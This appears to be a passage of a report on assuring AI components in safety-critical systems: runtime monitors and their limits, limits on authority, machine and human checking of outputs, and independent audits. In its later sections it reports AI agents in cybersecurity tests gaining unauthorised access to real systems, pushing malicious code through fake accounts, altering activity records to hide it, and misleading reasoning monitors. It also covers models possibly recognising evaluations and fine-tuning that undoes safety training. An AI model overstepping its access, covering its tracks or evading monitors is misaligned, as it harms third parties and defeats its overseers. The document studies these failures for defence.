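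A narrower operating domain makes the monitor's task easier. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing driving into very small domains, each with its own conventional monitor. In slow traffic, the monitor could use radar to trigger emergency braking. On a motorway, it could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead and slow the car gently. Another mechanism would have to recognise which domain the car was in, and engineers would have to assure it too. Changing the surroundings may be simpler. For example, a shuttle bus on an isolated track would not need sophisticated AI perception.

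### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A neural network is less trustworthy on inputs unlike its training data, so designers often add a detector that tries to recognise such inputs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for Britain's defence laboratory, divide a monitor into guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The detector can be part of the environment guard.

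The simplest detector rejects any image for which the network's own confidence is low. Others compare the network's internal values for a new image with those for its training images. Either kind produces a score, and engineers choose a threshold above which the system switches to its fallback. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also rejects more ordinary ones.

Suppose that a detector misses 20% of unfamiliar images and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones. At ten images a second, it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, even though these error rates might look respectable in a laboratory. Engineers could require five rejections in a row before the shuttle brakes, but that would add about half a second to the detection time, during which the shuttle would travel another 7.5 metres. Some false alarms would also remain, because successive images are similar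 and the detector tends to repeat its mistakes.

A measured miss rate also applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test. If testers try snow, smoke and animals, the result is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss an overturned lorry. Because of this limit, which resembles the problem with testing the network itself, the detector cannot support a claim of very rare failure.

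*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a company that builds AI for engineering and operations, accepts a model's confidence as useful evidence but not as an independent check. A model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions, and its confidence score shares its blind spots. A detector of unfamiliar inputs also gives no protection when the model makes a mistake on an ordinary image.

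Bloomfield and Rushby describe a different kind of warning, based on prediction. The system uses its current model of the road to predict what its sensors should report next, and treats a large difference as a warning. For instance, if a car ahead suddenly vanishes, an undetected white lorry may have moved in front of it. The system can then slow down before identifying the lorry. This method can reveal errors that a single image would not, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to provide only modest confidence.

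### When a new AI component needs no new safety argument

Developers retrain AI components often, and fully reassessing every version would be slow. If the monitor keeps the system safe whatever the component proposes, they should be able to replace the component and keep the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions for this. It calls the AI component a generator because it proposes actions, and its guarantee covers every possible generator, even one designed to defeat the monitor.

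A monitor that tests proposals one at a time may not qualify. Suppose that it wrongly accepts a dangerous action 5% of the time, and that every action the generator proposes is dangerous. If the generator tries again after each rejection, the chance that the monitor accepts something dangerous within k attempts is

1 − 0.95ᵏ,

which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. The generator does not have to be hostile, since many AI planners routinely try again. The calculation assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent. If it made exactly the same mistake about every proposal, extra attempts would not increase the risk.

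Wan and colleagues solve this by having the monitor certify a whole set of permitted actions at each step. The error rate must then be the chance that the set contains any dangerous action. The generator can make any number of attempts, because it can never obtain an action from outside the set. The generator must have no other route to the controls, and the monitor must run its checks even when the generator reports high confidence.

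Under these conditions, the chance of a safety violation during a run is at most

Γ + Σε + η.

Here Γ is the chance that the monitor's estimate of the vehicle's state is wrong at some point, Σε is the total chance of error in calculating the permitted sets, and η is the risk left over from the design, including the fallback. If a fixed calculation always produces a correct set from the state estimate, Σε is zero. If Γ and η are then each one in 10,000, the limit is one in 5,000 per run for any generator. The original Simplex design is a special case in which the monitor's state estimate is exact, so only η remains.

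The condition on η is demanding because it must hold even for a generator that triggers the fallback constantly. Suppose the brakes fail once in 1,000 uses. If the old AI component triggers them once in 100 runs, brake failure adds a risk of about one in 100,000 per run. A new component that triggers them on every run raises this to one in 1,000. An operator who calculated η from the old component's record would have to recalculate it for the new one.

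Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no monitor can overcome. Consider two situations that call for different decisions, such as an empty plastic sheet on the rails and a sheet with a person under it. Let α be the chance that the monitor permits a dangerous action when there is a person, β the chance that it stops the train for an empty sheet, and δ how well its sensor data distinguish the two cases, from zero for identical data to one for data that always differ. Then

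α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the data are identical and the railway wants to stop for only 1% of empty sheets, the monitor will let the train continue in at least 99% of the cases with a person. If δ is 0.3, it will still do so in at least 69% of them. Better software cannot lower these minimums because the data lack the necessary information. The railway can install better sensors, keep people off the track, or choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as stopping for every sheet.

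These results are mathematical proofs that assume engineers already know which actions are safe in each state. That assumption is reasonable for an aircraft that must stay inside a boundary, but much harder to meet for a car on a busy street.

### Letting a monitor use AI outputs

Bansal and colleagues began with a monitor that was safe but sometimes stopped the car unnecessarily for obstacles beside its path, because its lidar detector could find obstacles but not determine which lane they were in. The car's AI could identify the lanes, but safety standards normally prohibit a monitor from relying on unverified AI.

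They found that the monitor could use some AI outputs without losing its original guarantee. The test is how information flows through the car's software:

- **Independent functions:** No information flows between the function and the AI obstacle detector in either direction. The monitor may use these functions, and Bansal and colleagues put lane detection in this group.
- **Upstream functions:** The function supplies information to the AI obstacle detector. The monitor may not use it, because a single fault could make both the AI and the monitor miss an obstacle.
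- **Downstream functions:** The function uses the detector's results, as a route planner does. Bansal and colleagues exclude these because they would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger of driving into oncoming traffic, so its designers have to rely on lane detection anyway, much as they rely on the brakes. The guarantee covers only cases where the obstacle detector fails and lane detection works. If both fail, using the lane information makes the monitor less effective. For example, if each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each link, the chance of a dangerous decision is 75% without a monitor, 50% with the original monitor and 62.5% with the new one.

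Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario. They made the AI miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored AI crashed every time, while both monitored versions always stopped without a collision. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but the car finished only one run in ten with the original monitor. It finished seven with the new monitor, because that monitor usually eased off the accelerator instead of braking hard.

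In a separate simulator, the monitor also reported the missed obstacle to the AI planner so that it could choose another route. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. Completing a run depended on the planner changing lanes before the car entered the braking zone.

Ten runs without a crash are very weak evidence of a low failure rate, so the safety claim depends on the proof and its assumptions. The proof assumes working sensors and covers only stationary obstacles and vehicles moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian who steps into the road. The assumption of independence also may not hold, because one neural network produced both the lane and the obstacle information from the same sensors. Glare or a fault in a shared part of the network could corrupt both.

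### When a fallback is usable

A monitor is only as useful as the action it can take. A usable fallback has to meet several conditions:

- The system can reach it in time from every state that the monitor allows.
- It works without the component that has failed, and without any sensor or power supply that failed with it.
- It remains safe until people can repair the system or take over.
- It is reliable enough for the number of times the system will need it.

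A train that stops on open track usually meets these conditions, but a stopped robotaxi may not, because it can block other people. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency services. Shutting down a reactor can be complex and require expert staff as well as automatic equipment. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so when a monitor disconnects one of its systems, another must take over the same function. If the only alternative is a second copy of the same neural network, both copies may have the fault that triggered the monitor.

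A monitor also cannot recognise some harms because they are too hard to specify. Suppose a language model summarises control-room alarms. A conventional program can check that every urgent alarm appears in the summary, but it cannot reliably detect wording that would lead an operator to respond to the wrong one first. The system can easily switch back to the full list of alarms, but nothing triggers the switch if the program finds no error.

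The same problem arises when an AI agent causes harm through steps that are each acceptable on their own. An agent might make 100 small payments that each pass a check but together empty an account. The monitor can check the running total if someone has thought of this case, but it cannot check for a kind of harm that nobody has described. An operator has to rely on other measures for those harms, such as limiting what the agent can do or having a person review its work.

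## How far do limits on authority and checks on outputs reduce the need to inspect?

If an AI component can only give advice, a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. An operator who cannot inspect the component can restrict what it can do, or have a program or a person check its outputs. These measures reduce how much anyone has to rely on the component, though they do not explain why it behaves as it does.

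### Limiting what the component can do

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance by the US cybersecurity agency and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, for example in a dam or a water treatment works. The agencies' firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such places. They say AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and warn that it can give operators plausible but false information.

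An assessor has less to establish about an AI component when the component can do less. Small predictive models already run near the equipment to detect early signs of faults. Language models usually run in the company's business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

| Arrangement | What a wrong output can do | What the assessor still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The AI receives exported data and has no path back | Mislead people who read its reports | The path really is closed, and people check reports before acting on them |
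| The AI advises an operator | Prompt a wrong action, or discourage a necessary one | The operator can recognise bad advice in time |
| The AI chooses from a short list of actions | Cause any harm that those actions can do in combination | No combination is dangerous, and the AI has no other way to act |
| The AI controls equipment within fixed limits | Move the equipment anywhere inside the limits | Every state inside the limits is safe, and something other than the AI enforces them |

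For the first arrangement, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out, so that the AI never needs a standing connection into the plant's network. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software prefers to enforce the one-way flow with hardware. A data diode is a link that physically carries signals only one way, from the more trusted system to the less trusted one. An assessor who examines the diode can conclude that no command from the AI will return along that link, whatever the AI produces. Like a conclusion drawn from inspecting the AI, this one can cover outputs that nobody has tested.

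People can still carry information the other way. If an engineer reads the AI's recommended setting on the business network and types it into the control system, the AI has influenced the plant despite the diode. The same can happen when someone transfers files on a memory stick. The diode blocks direct commands, but somebody still needs to check the AI's advice.

A component that only reads data can also cause trouble. The agencies describe a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company requires that data collection use no more than 80% of the network's capacity and that false alarms be rare. Without these conditions, the AI could slow the network or distract the operators. The main risk the agencies identify, replacing equipment too early, is modest. A missed failure would leave the company no worse off than before if it had kept up its ordinary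 maintenance.

Some uses require the AI to act. If conventional software limits it to a short list of permitted actions, analysts can examine that list completely. Ten permitted actions allow 100,000 possible sequences of five, and a simulator could try them all from a given starting state. With 1,000 actions, there are 10¹⁵ such sequences. An AI agent that can write and run its own commands has no short list of actions for analysts to examine.

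Limits on the size and speed of changes also help. Suppose an AI may change the temperature of cooling water by no more than 0.5 degrees an hour, and staff compare it with a separate thermometer every four hours. The largest error before a check is

0.5 degrees per hour × 4 hours = 2 degrees.

If the plant can safely tolerate three degrees, the analyst does not need to know why the AI chose a setting. The argument depends on the limiter, the thermometer and the staff, all of which an assessor can examine. The agencies nevertheless urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points where a person must intervene.

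### Isolation needs its own evidence

All these limits assume that the AI has no other route to the equipment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which a similar assumption was false. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

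Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an earlier account of three of the cases, reports that neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about the open connection. The first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. That search missed some records, and Anthropic didn't find the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

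Anthropic's models used a path that somebody had left open by mistake, and Anthropic believes that checking every internet connection beforehand would have helped reveal it sooner. Such a check might not have found the flaw that OpenAI's models used, because nobody knew it existed, so operators also need to watch for unexpected traffic while the system is running.

When isolation fails, safety depends on the component's behaviour, which nobody was able to inspect. Anthropic recreated part of the situation in a simulation and found that Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The company is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. It believes proper isolation would have prevented the original incidents, but describes isolation as only one of several necessary layers.

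These models had instructions to attack something, whereas a program that predicts pump failures would not search for a way out. An open connection would still be a risk, because an outsider could use it to reach the plant.

The task force recommends that nuclear operators evaluate and justify any physical isolation that their security depends on. They should consider what people do before and after maintenance or training, since somebody may connect a device and forget to remove it. The task force also recommends confirming whether software is running in a test environment or on the real system, a distinction that was confused in Anthropic's tests. A dated test of every route, repeated whenever the network changes, would be better evidence than a network diagram, which shows only what the designers intended.

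### Checking each output by machine

Finding a good plan can be much harder than checking one. Suppose 20 trains have to pass through a junction one at a time. They can do so in

20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸

different orders. To check that one proposed timetable leaves enough time between trains, a program only has to compare each train with the one before it, which takes 19 comparisons. If the program is correct, it makes no difference to this check whether a neural network, an experienced planner or a random guess produced the timetable.

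Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to schedules, software and physical designs. A design's origin does not matter if the design satisfies verification tools that engineers have built and assured in the traditional way. In one common method, a language model translates plain-language requirements into a formal description, then uses any error reported by a verification tool to revise it. As with a runtime monitor, repeated attempts give a faulty answer more chances to pass the check.

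Aviation authorities already apply a similar principle to development tools. Qualifying a tool means showing that a project can rely on it for a particular purpose. EASA accepts that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If safety-related work relies on outputs without such verification, EASA wants the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk.

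DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools, follows the same rule. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's explanatory paper *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020) gives the example of a compiler. A compiler is complicated and could introduce errors, but it normally needs no qualification because developers test the program it produces. By the same reasoning, an AI could write flight software if developers verified the code as thoroughly as code from any other source.

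In aviation, the evidence required for a tool depends on the harm it could do. A program that generates source code for the most critical flight software has to meet 76 objectives if nobody reviews that code. A tool that only looks for errors usually has to meet 14, because it can miss an error but cannot put one into the software. Those 14 objectives require no evidence about how the tool was developed, which the forum describes as "a full black box approach". Aviation therefore already accepts some black boxes, as tools on the ground that only check.

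Pothon explains in *Dissimilar tools* (2015) that checking an unqualified code generator's output earns less credit than qualifying the generator, because developers still have to carry out all the usual tests on the finished software. Pothon adds that automatic checking works best when the correct output can be defined precisely, as with a configuration file, while complex source code needs a combination of qualified tools, analysis and manual review.

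The checker must also not make the same mistakes as the generator. Pothon recommends separate developers or a different technical method, and rules out shared code libraries. A language model that reviews its own code does not meet this standard, and a second model trained on much of the same text might not either.

The checker also needs justification. For tools at the four higher qualification levels, the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that the programs used to build or verify them also need qualification, unless somebody verifies those programs' outputs. This chain of justification is shorter if the checker is small enough to inspect.

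### A proof checker at work

A model checker is a program that tries to prove that a design always obeys a stated rule, or to find a case where it does not. Such programs can be large and hard to qualify. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, a 2017 study for NASA, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues examined an alternative in which the model checker writes a proof certificate that a separate program can verify, and developers qualify only that second program. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues showed in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* that this was feasible for a model checker called Kind 2.

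An AI could supply the proof instead. Consider a pump that fills a tank, which overflows if the water rises above 100 centimetres. The system repeats two steps every minute:

1. If the pump is on, the water rises by at most 5 centimetres. If it is off, the water does not rise.
2. The controller reads the level. It switches the pump on if the level is below 90 centimetres and off otherwise.

The water starts at 50 centimetres with the pump on, and the task is to prove that the level never exceeds 100. Knowing only that the current level is 100 or less is not enough to prove that the next level will be too, because the level could be 98 with the pump on and then rise to 103.

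The proof needs an extra fact. Suppose the AI proposes that the level is below 90 whenever the pump is on. The checker then confirms each part of the argument:

- At the start the pump is on and the level is 50, so the extra fact is true.
- If the pump is on, the level is below 90 and can rise only to below 95. If the pump is off, the level does not rise. It therefore stays at 100 or less in both cases.
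- The controller leaves the pump on only if the new level is below 90, so the extra fact is still true a minute later.

The same argument applies to every later minute, so it covers any length of time. If the AI had proposed "below 80" instead, the checker would have rejected it, because the water could rise from 79 to 84 with the pump still on. A bad suggestion wastes time but cannot make a correct checker accept a false proof.

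Inspectors would therefore examine the checker and the description of the tank instead of the AI. For this one output, the checker replaces the part of inspection that shows the output meets the specification, but it does not show that the specification is right.

### What the checker leaves open

The tank could still overflow if a leaking valve let in water while the pump was off, or if the level sensor stuck at 60 centimetres. The proof would remain valid because the description it relies on leaves out both faults. Overflow may not be the most serious danger if a dry tank would damage equipment that depends on the water.

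The task force likewise warns that mathematical analysis can compare nuclear software only with a reference, which may not reflect what nuclear safety requires. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, adds that people and institutions have to choose the properties to be verified, because a formal certificate establishes only what the specification contains.

Gopinath also points out that a specification must state what the system should be able to do. A system that refuses every useful task can satisfy a list of prohibitions. In the tank example, a controller that never switched on the pump would pass the overflow check.

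Some outputs need a human reviewer because no available checker can assess them. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that an aerodynamic simulator might not be able to handle an aeroplane with different left and right sides, so an unusually original design could be the hardest to check. Engineers also have no reliable way to analyse a proposed strategy for a complicated real-world situation, and no program can reliably check the wording of a control-room alarm summary.

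### When human review counts

EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely, a problem known as automation bias. They give no error rates, so their argument gives a reason for concern but doesn't show how much protection a particular reviewer provides.

The frequency of an AI's errors can lead people to ignore its warnings or to accept its recommendations without checking them. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 pumps a week, two of which are about to fail. If it detects both and wrongly flags 2% of the other 998, the maintenance team receives about 22 warnings, about 20 of them false, and may start to ignore them. If instead the AI gives 1,000 recommendations and 999 are right, a reviewer has little reason to expect an error in the next one. CISA therefore advises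 operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

Reviewers also need information that does not come from the AI. In its July account of its incidents, Anthropic relied partly on the models' written reasoning to conclude that the models had believed the real systems were simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. By then, its staff had changed the evidence at various points in the records, rerun the models from those points, and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated.

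Automated monitors made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested new ones that read a model's reasoning. They missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake. In another test, separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 saw individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the preceding reasoning, and they were much more likely to interpret the evidence as signs of a real system. This test used AI models, so it does not measure how control-room staff would behave, but it suggests having reviewers examine the original data and record their own judgement before they read the AI's explanation, as a precaution.

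People may still make the wrong decision when the right information is available. In 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that the pilots knew earlier 737 models, in which smoke would have suggested a problem with the right engine. They shut down the right engine, although several instruments had correctly indicated a problem with the left, and increased power on the left engine, which then failed. The aircraft crashed near Kegworth and 47 people died.

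Competence therefore includes knowing how this particular system differs from familiar ones and being able to judge its output. The task force warns that manually verifying a software tool's output is difficult and adds its own uncertainty. CISA recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or what they can see and hear.

A reviewer who has to approve 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the reviewer can complete only 96 per shift, so the operator must hire more reviewers, reduce the number of recommendations or stop claiming that reviewers check them all.

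A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and refusing has to be practical. If the plant cannot run without the AI, or the staff have forgotten how to run it manually, the reviewer will be under strong pressure to approve. CISA warns about this loss of skill and advises operators to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual control. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions.

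An operator can measure the result by secretly adding known errors to the reviewers' work, with safeguards to ensure that nobody acts on them. By the 3/n rule, catching all of 60 representative errors would support a claim that reviewers miss no more than 5%. The word "representative" is important. Suppose that 80% of the AI's errors are obvious and 20% are plausible, and that reviewers miss 1% of the obvious ones and 70% of the plausible ones. The overall share that they miss is

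0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.148, or about 15%.

A test that used only obvious errors would give a miss rate of 1% for the reviewer, but the true rate is about one in seven. If the AI made one error in 1,000 outputs, about one in 7,000 outputs would still contain an error that the reviewer had approved.

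## What can independent assessors establish without full access?

The people who review an AI's outputs usually work for the operator, who wants the system to run. An outside assessor has less reason to approve it and is less likely to be biased, but can still find only the problems that their level of access lets them detect.

Suppose a railway hires a university team with no ties to the maker of its obstacle detector. If the maker only lets the team submit images and see the detector's outputs, the team is impartial but still studying a black box. The maker's own engineers can see the weights and training data, but they have a conflict of interest because their employer wants to sell the product.

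### What makes an assessor independent

In its 2026 common position on nuclear software, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires a documented review of each safety system by competent people. They must be organisationally separate from the supplier and have no part in developing, producing or procuring the system, which also rules out the operator's purchasing staff. The assessors set the scope and depth of the review themselves. They must also:

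- examine the final version of the software, and the process, people and tools that produced it
- use different tools from the developers where practicable, and justify any overlap in a written plan
- record anything that the developers have not adequately implemented, justified or understood, and send it to them for a response
- include their comments on the responses in the final report.

A written exchange between the assessors and the supplier makes it harder for the supplier to avoid awkward questions, because a regulator can later check whether the assessors got proper answers.

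The task force also warns that independence can leave assessors with less information, competence and familiarity with the system. An outsider might need weeks to learn which weather conditions cause a detector to make errors, something an engineer who has worked on it for five years may already know. The task force therefore wants the assessment plan agreed early, so that the supplier can set aside the necessary people and documents.

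An assessor's independence cannot make up for missing access. For smart sensors, the task force says that only an independent assessment with full access to the design documents can demonstrate high reliability. No such documents exist for a neural network's learned behaviour, so even full disclosure would not meet this standard.

### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. White-box access includes everything in the two levels above it in the table. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an assessor could have the development records without the weights.

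| Access | What the assessor can do | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and read outputs | Failures that the chosen inputs trigger |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each possible answer | How close the system came to a different answer |
| White-box | Read all weights and internal values, and retrain the model | Rare weaknesses, hidden abilities and some causes of failure |
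| Outside-the-box | Read the code, training data, methods and internal test results | Flaws in the data and shortcuts in development |

With queries alone, an assessor cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten, and a filter blocks 99% of those answers. The assessor sees a failure rate of

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000.

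An unfiltered model that rarely gave dangerous answers could produce the same result. If the provider later relaxed the first system's filter so that it blocked only 90% of dangerous answers, the rate would rise to one in 100, and assessors could not have foreseen this from the original test.

White-box access makes the search for weaknesses much faster. An assessor limited to queries might need about 10,000 of them to find out how each pixel in a grey 100-by-100 image affects a detector's score, changing one pixel at a time. With the weights, a single calculation gives all 10,000 effects. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model, whose weights they could use, and then trying them on the closed ones.

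Further training can expose abilities that a model does not normally show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. An operator who relies on a model's refusal to perform a task would want to know how easily further training could undo that refusal.

Internal values can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues consider an auditor who wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. Sample conversations might miss the problem. If classifiers could not tell from the model's internal values whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model makes no such adjustment, although the classifiers might be too weak.

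Development records can reveal problems in the training data. Birhane and colleagues, and separately Thiel, found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used data sets. Records of internal tests also help assessors choose tests that the developer has not already run.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries provide direct evidence about the system, work with any type of model and carry less risk of leaks. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, who also consider queries useful but too limited for a rigorous audit.

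Even full access does not make up for the missing specification, and an assessor cannot infer from a failed attack how often the system will fail in service.

### How suppliers can give access without disclosure

Suppliers worry that assessors will leak their weights or trade secrets. One solution is for assessors to work on monitored computers at the supplier's premises and take no copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Companies planning a merger use a similar arrangement, called a "clean room", in which a separate team studies confidential information and takes no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest.

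Assessors can also work remotely by sending their analysis program to the supplier, whose computers run it on the real model and return only the results. The supplier can provide an imitation model for developing the program. It is difficult to decide which results are safe to release. For example, an assessor who learns that an incoming value is 2, and that a weight multiplied by it is 0.6, can calculate that the weight is 0.3. Enough results of this kind would reveal the whole network. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

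A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. The supplier can load the weights and the assessor can load private tests without either seeing the other's material, so the supplier cannot train the model to pass those tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software group OpenMined tried such a system with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), using Nvidia H100 chips. By January 2026 the trials had covered only small systems that were not in commercial use. Assessors would need proof that the weights in the enclave were the ones customers used.

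Under an escrow agreement, a neutral party keeps a copy of the weights and records, which it releases in agreed circumstances, such as if the supplier closes or after an accident. After an accident, investigators could examine the exact version that failed. Escrow provides no evidence before deployment unless the agreement also lets an assessor examine the copy.

### Who assesses advanced AI, and who pays?

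Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on third-party safety assessment of the most advanced AI. They include staff at non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research, and at government bodies such as AISI, which has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of the private work. Several companies have also given METR access to their models and free tokens (units of model use).

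Most assessors can only query a model, often for just a few weeks or days before release. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that severely limit the number of queries, update a model in the middle of a test, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their computers are busy. These changes may leave an assessor unable to tell which model produced the results.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit can justify. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

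| Level | Typical work | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, with queries and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with partial internals, records and staff interviews | Careless practice and selective reporting of tests | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
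| 3 | Years, with full internals and authority to examine anything | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams, with unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

By January 2026, assessors had reached only the first level in practice. Brundage and colleagues considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible at the time.

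METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier assessments had involved. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models and, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. The companies kept some control over publication. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary of METR's announcement, says that each company received a private report and could approve the public use of its non-public evidence.

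Access still depends on companies and governments. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic released the model without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later in September, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the White House wanted to secure American systems first. One of the models was Claude Opus 5.5, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of it, done in partnership with Anthropic and dated the day of its release. A private American assessor could therefore examine a model that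 a foreign government's testers might not have received.

These assessments are of limited help to a railway or power station. Most concentrate on deception and on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, whereas control room staff need to know whether a model will leave an urgent alarm out of a summary. The nuclear task force therefore requires assessors to follow any generic assessment with one for the specific application. Generic assessments can still be useful, because a supplier may open its records once for many customers even if it would refuse each customer separately.

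### What have outsiders found?

In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the section making this argument, with access to non-public material, and originally found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR has since published an updated review.

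This finding means that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be low, not that the risk was high. METR had to study Anthropic's argument to find the weakness and could not have found it by querying the model. An outside assessor of a reactor or railway could do the same by checking whether the evidence in an assurance case supports its claims.

AISI found dangerous behaviour in the models themselves during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026) reports that AI agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI recorded 19 incidents, 17 involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone questioned the code, the agent altered its earlier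 activity records to make them look harmless, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the providers' safety filters, so the 10 runs do not indicate how often customers would see such behaviour. But the tests showed what the models might do if the filters failed, which would have been harder to discover with ordinary access. The agents also contacted real people, which exposed a weakness in AISI's precautions. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted and it has since improved its isolation and monitoring.

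AISI and Anthropic then analysed the incident separately. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training could have improved, or the newer models could have recognised that they were being evaluated. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, so assessors would need evidence from inside the models, or from conditions the models could not tell apart from real use.

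### Does a certificate survive an update?

An assessment describes the version the assessors examined. If an audit begins on a model's release day and takes two months, and the provider replaces the model every three months, the findings describe the current version for only one month in three. The nuclear task force warns that certification loses much of its value when the installed version differs from the certified one, and makes the operator responsible for checking that the two match.

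Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding should name the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it depends on, and should lapse automatically when one of these changes materially. The safety settings matter because a provider could relax a filter, as in the earlier example, without changing the weights. The proposal also matches the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Assessors might review a company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change daily.

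There is no agreement on how large a change must be before the finding lapses. A strict rule could cancel a certificate over a harmless correction, but a looser one could miss a dangerous change. An operator with its own copy of the model can avoid much of the problem by freezing the version, though known faults then remain until someone assesses the repair.

A customer of a remote service can look for unannounced changes by sending the same questions repeatedly. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same question, and an update changes 1% of its answers. The chance that n randomly chosen questions reveal the update is

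1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at about 300 questions. An update that altered one answer in a million would probably escape notice, even if that answer concerned an emergency. The check can therefore cancel a certificate but cannot prove that it is still valid.

### Would a second assessor find what the first one missed?

Suppose each of two assessors misses 20% of serious faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss

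0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%.

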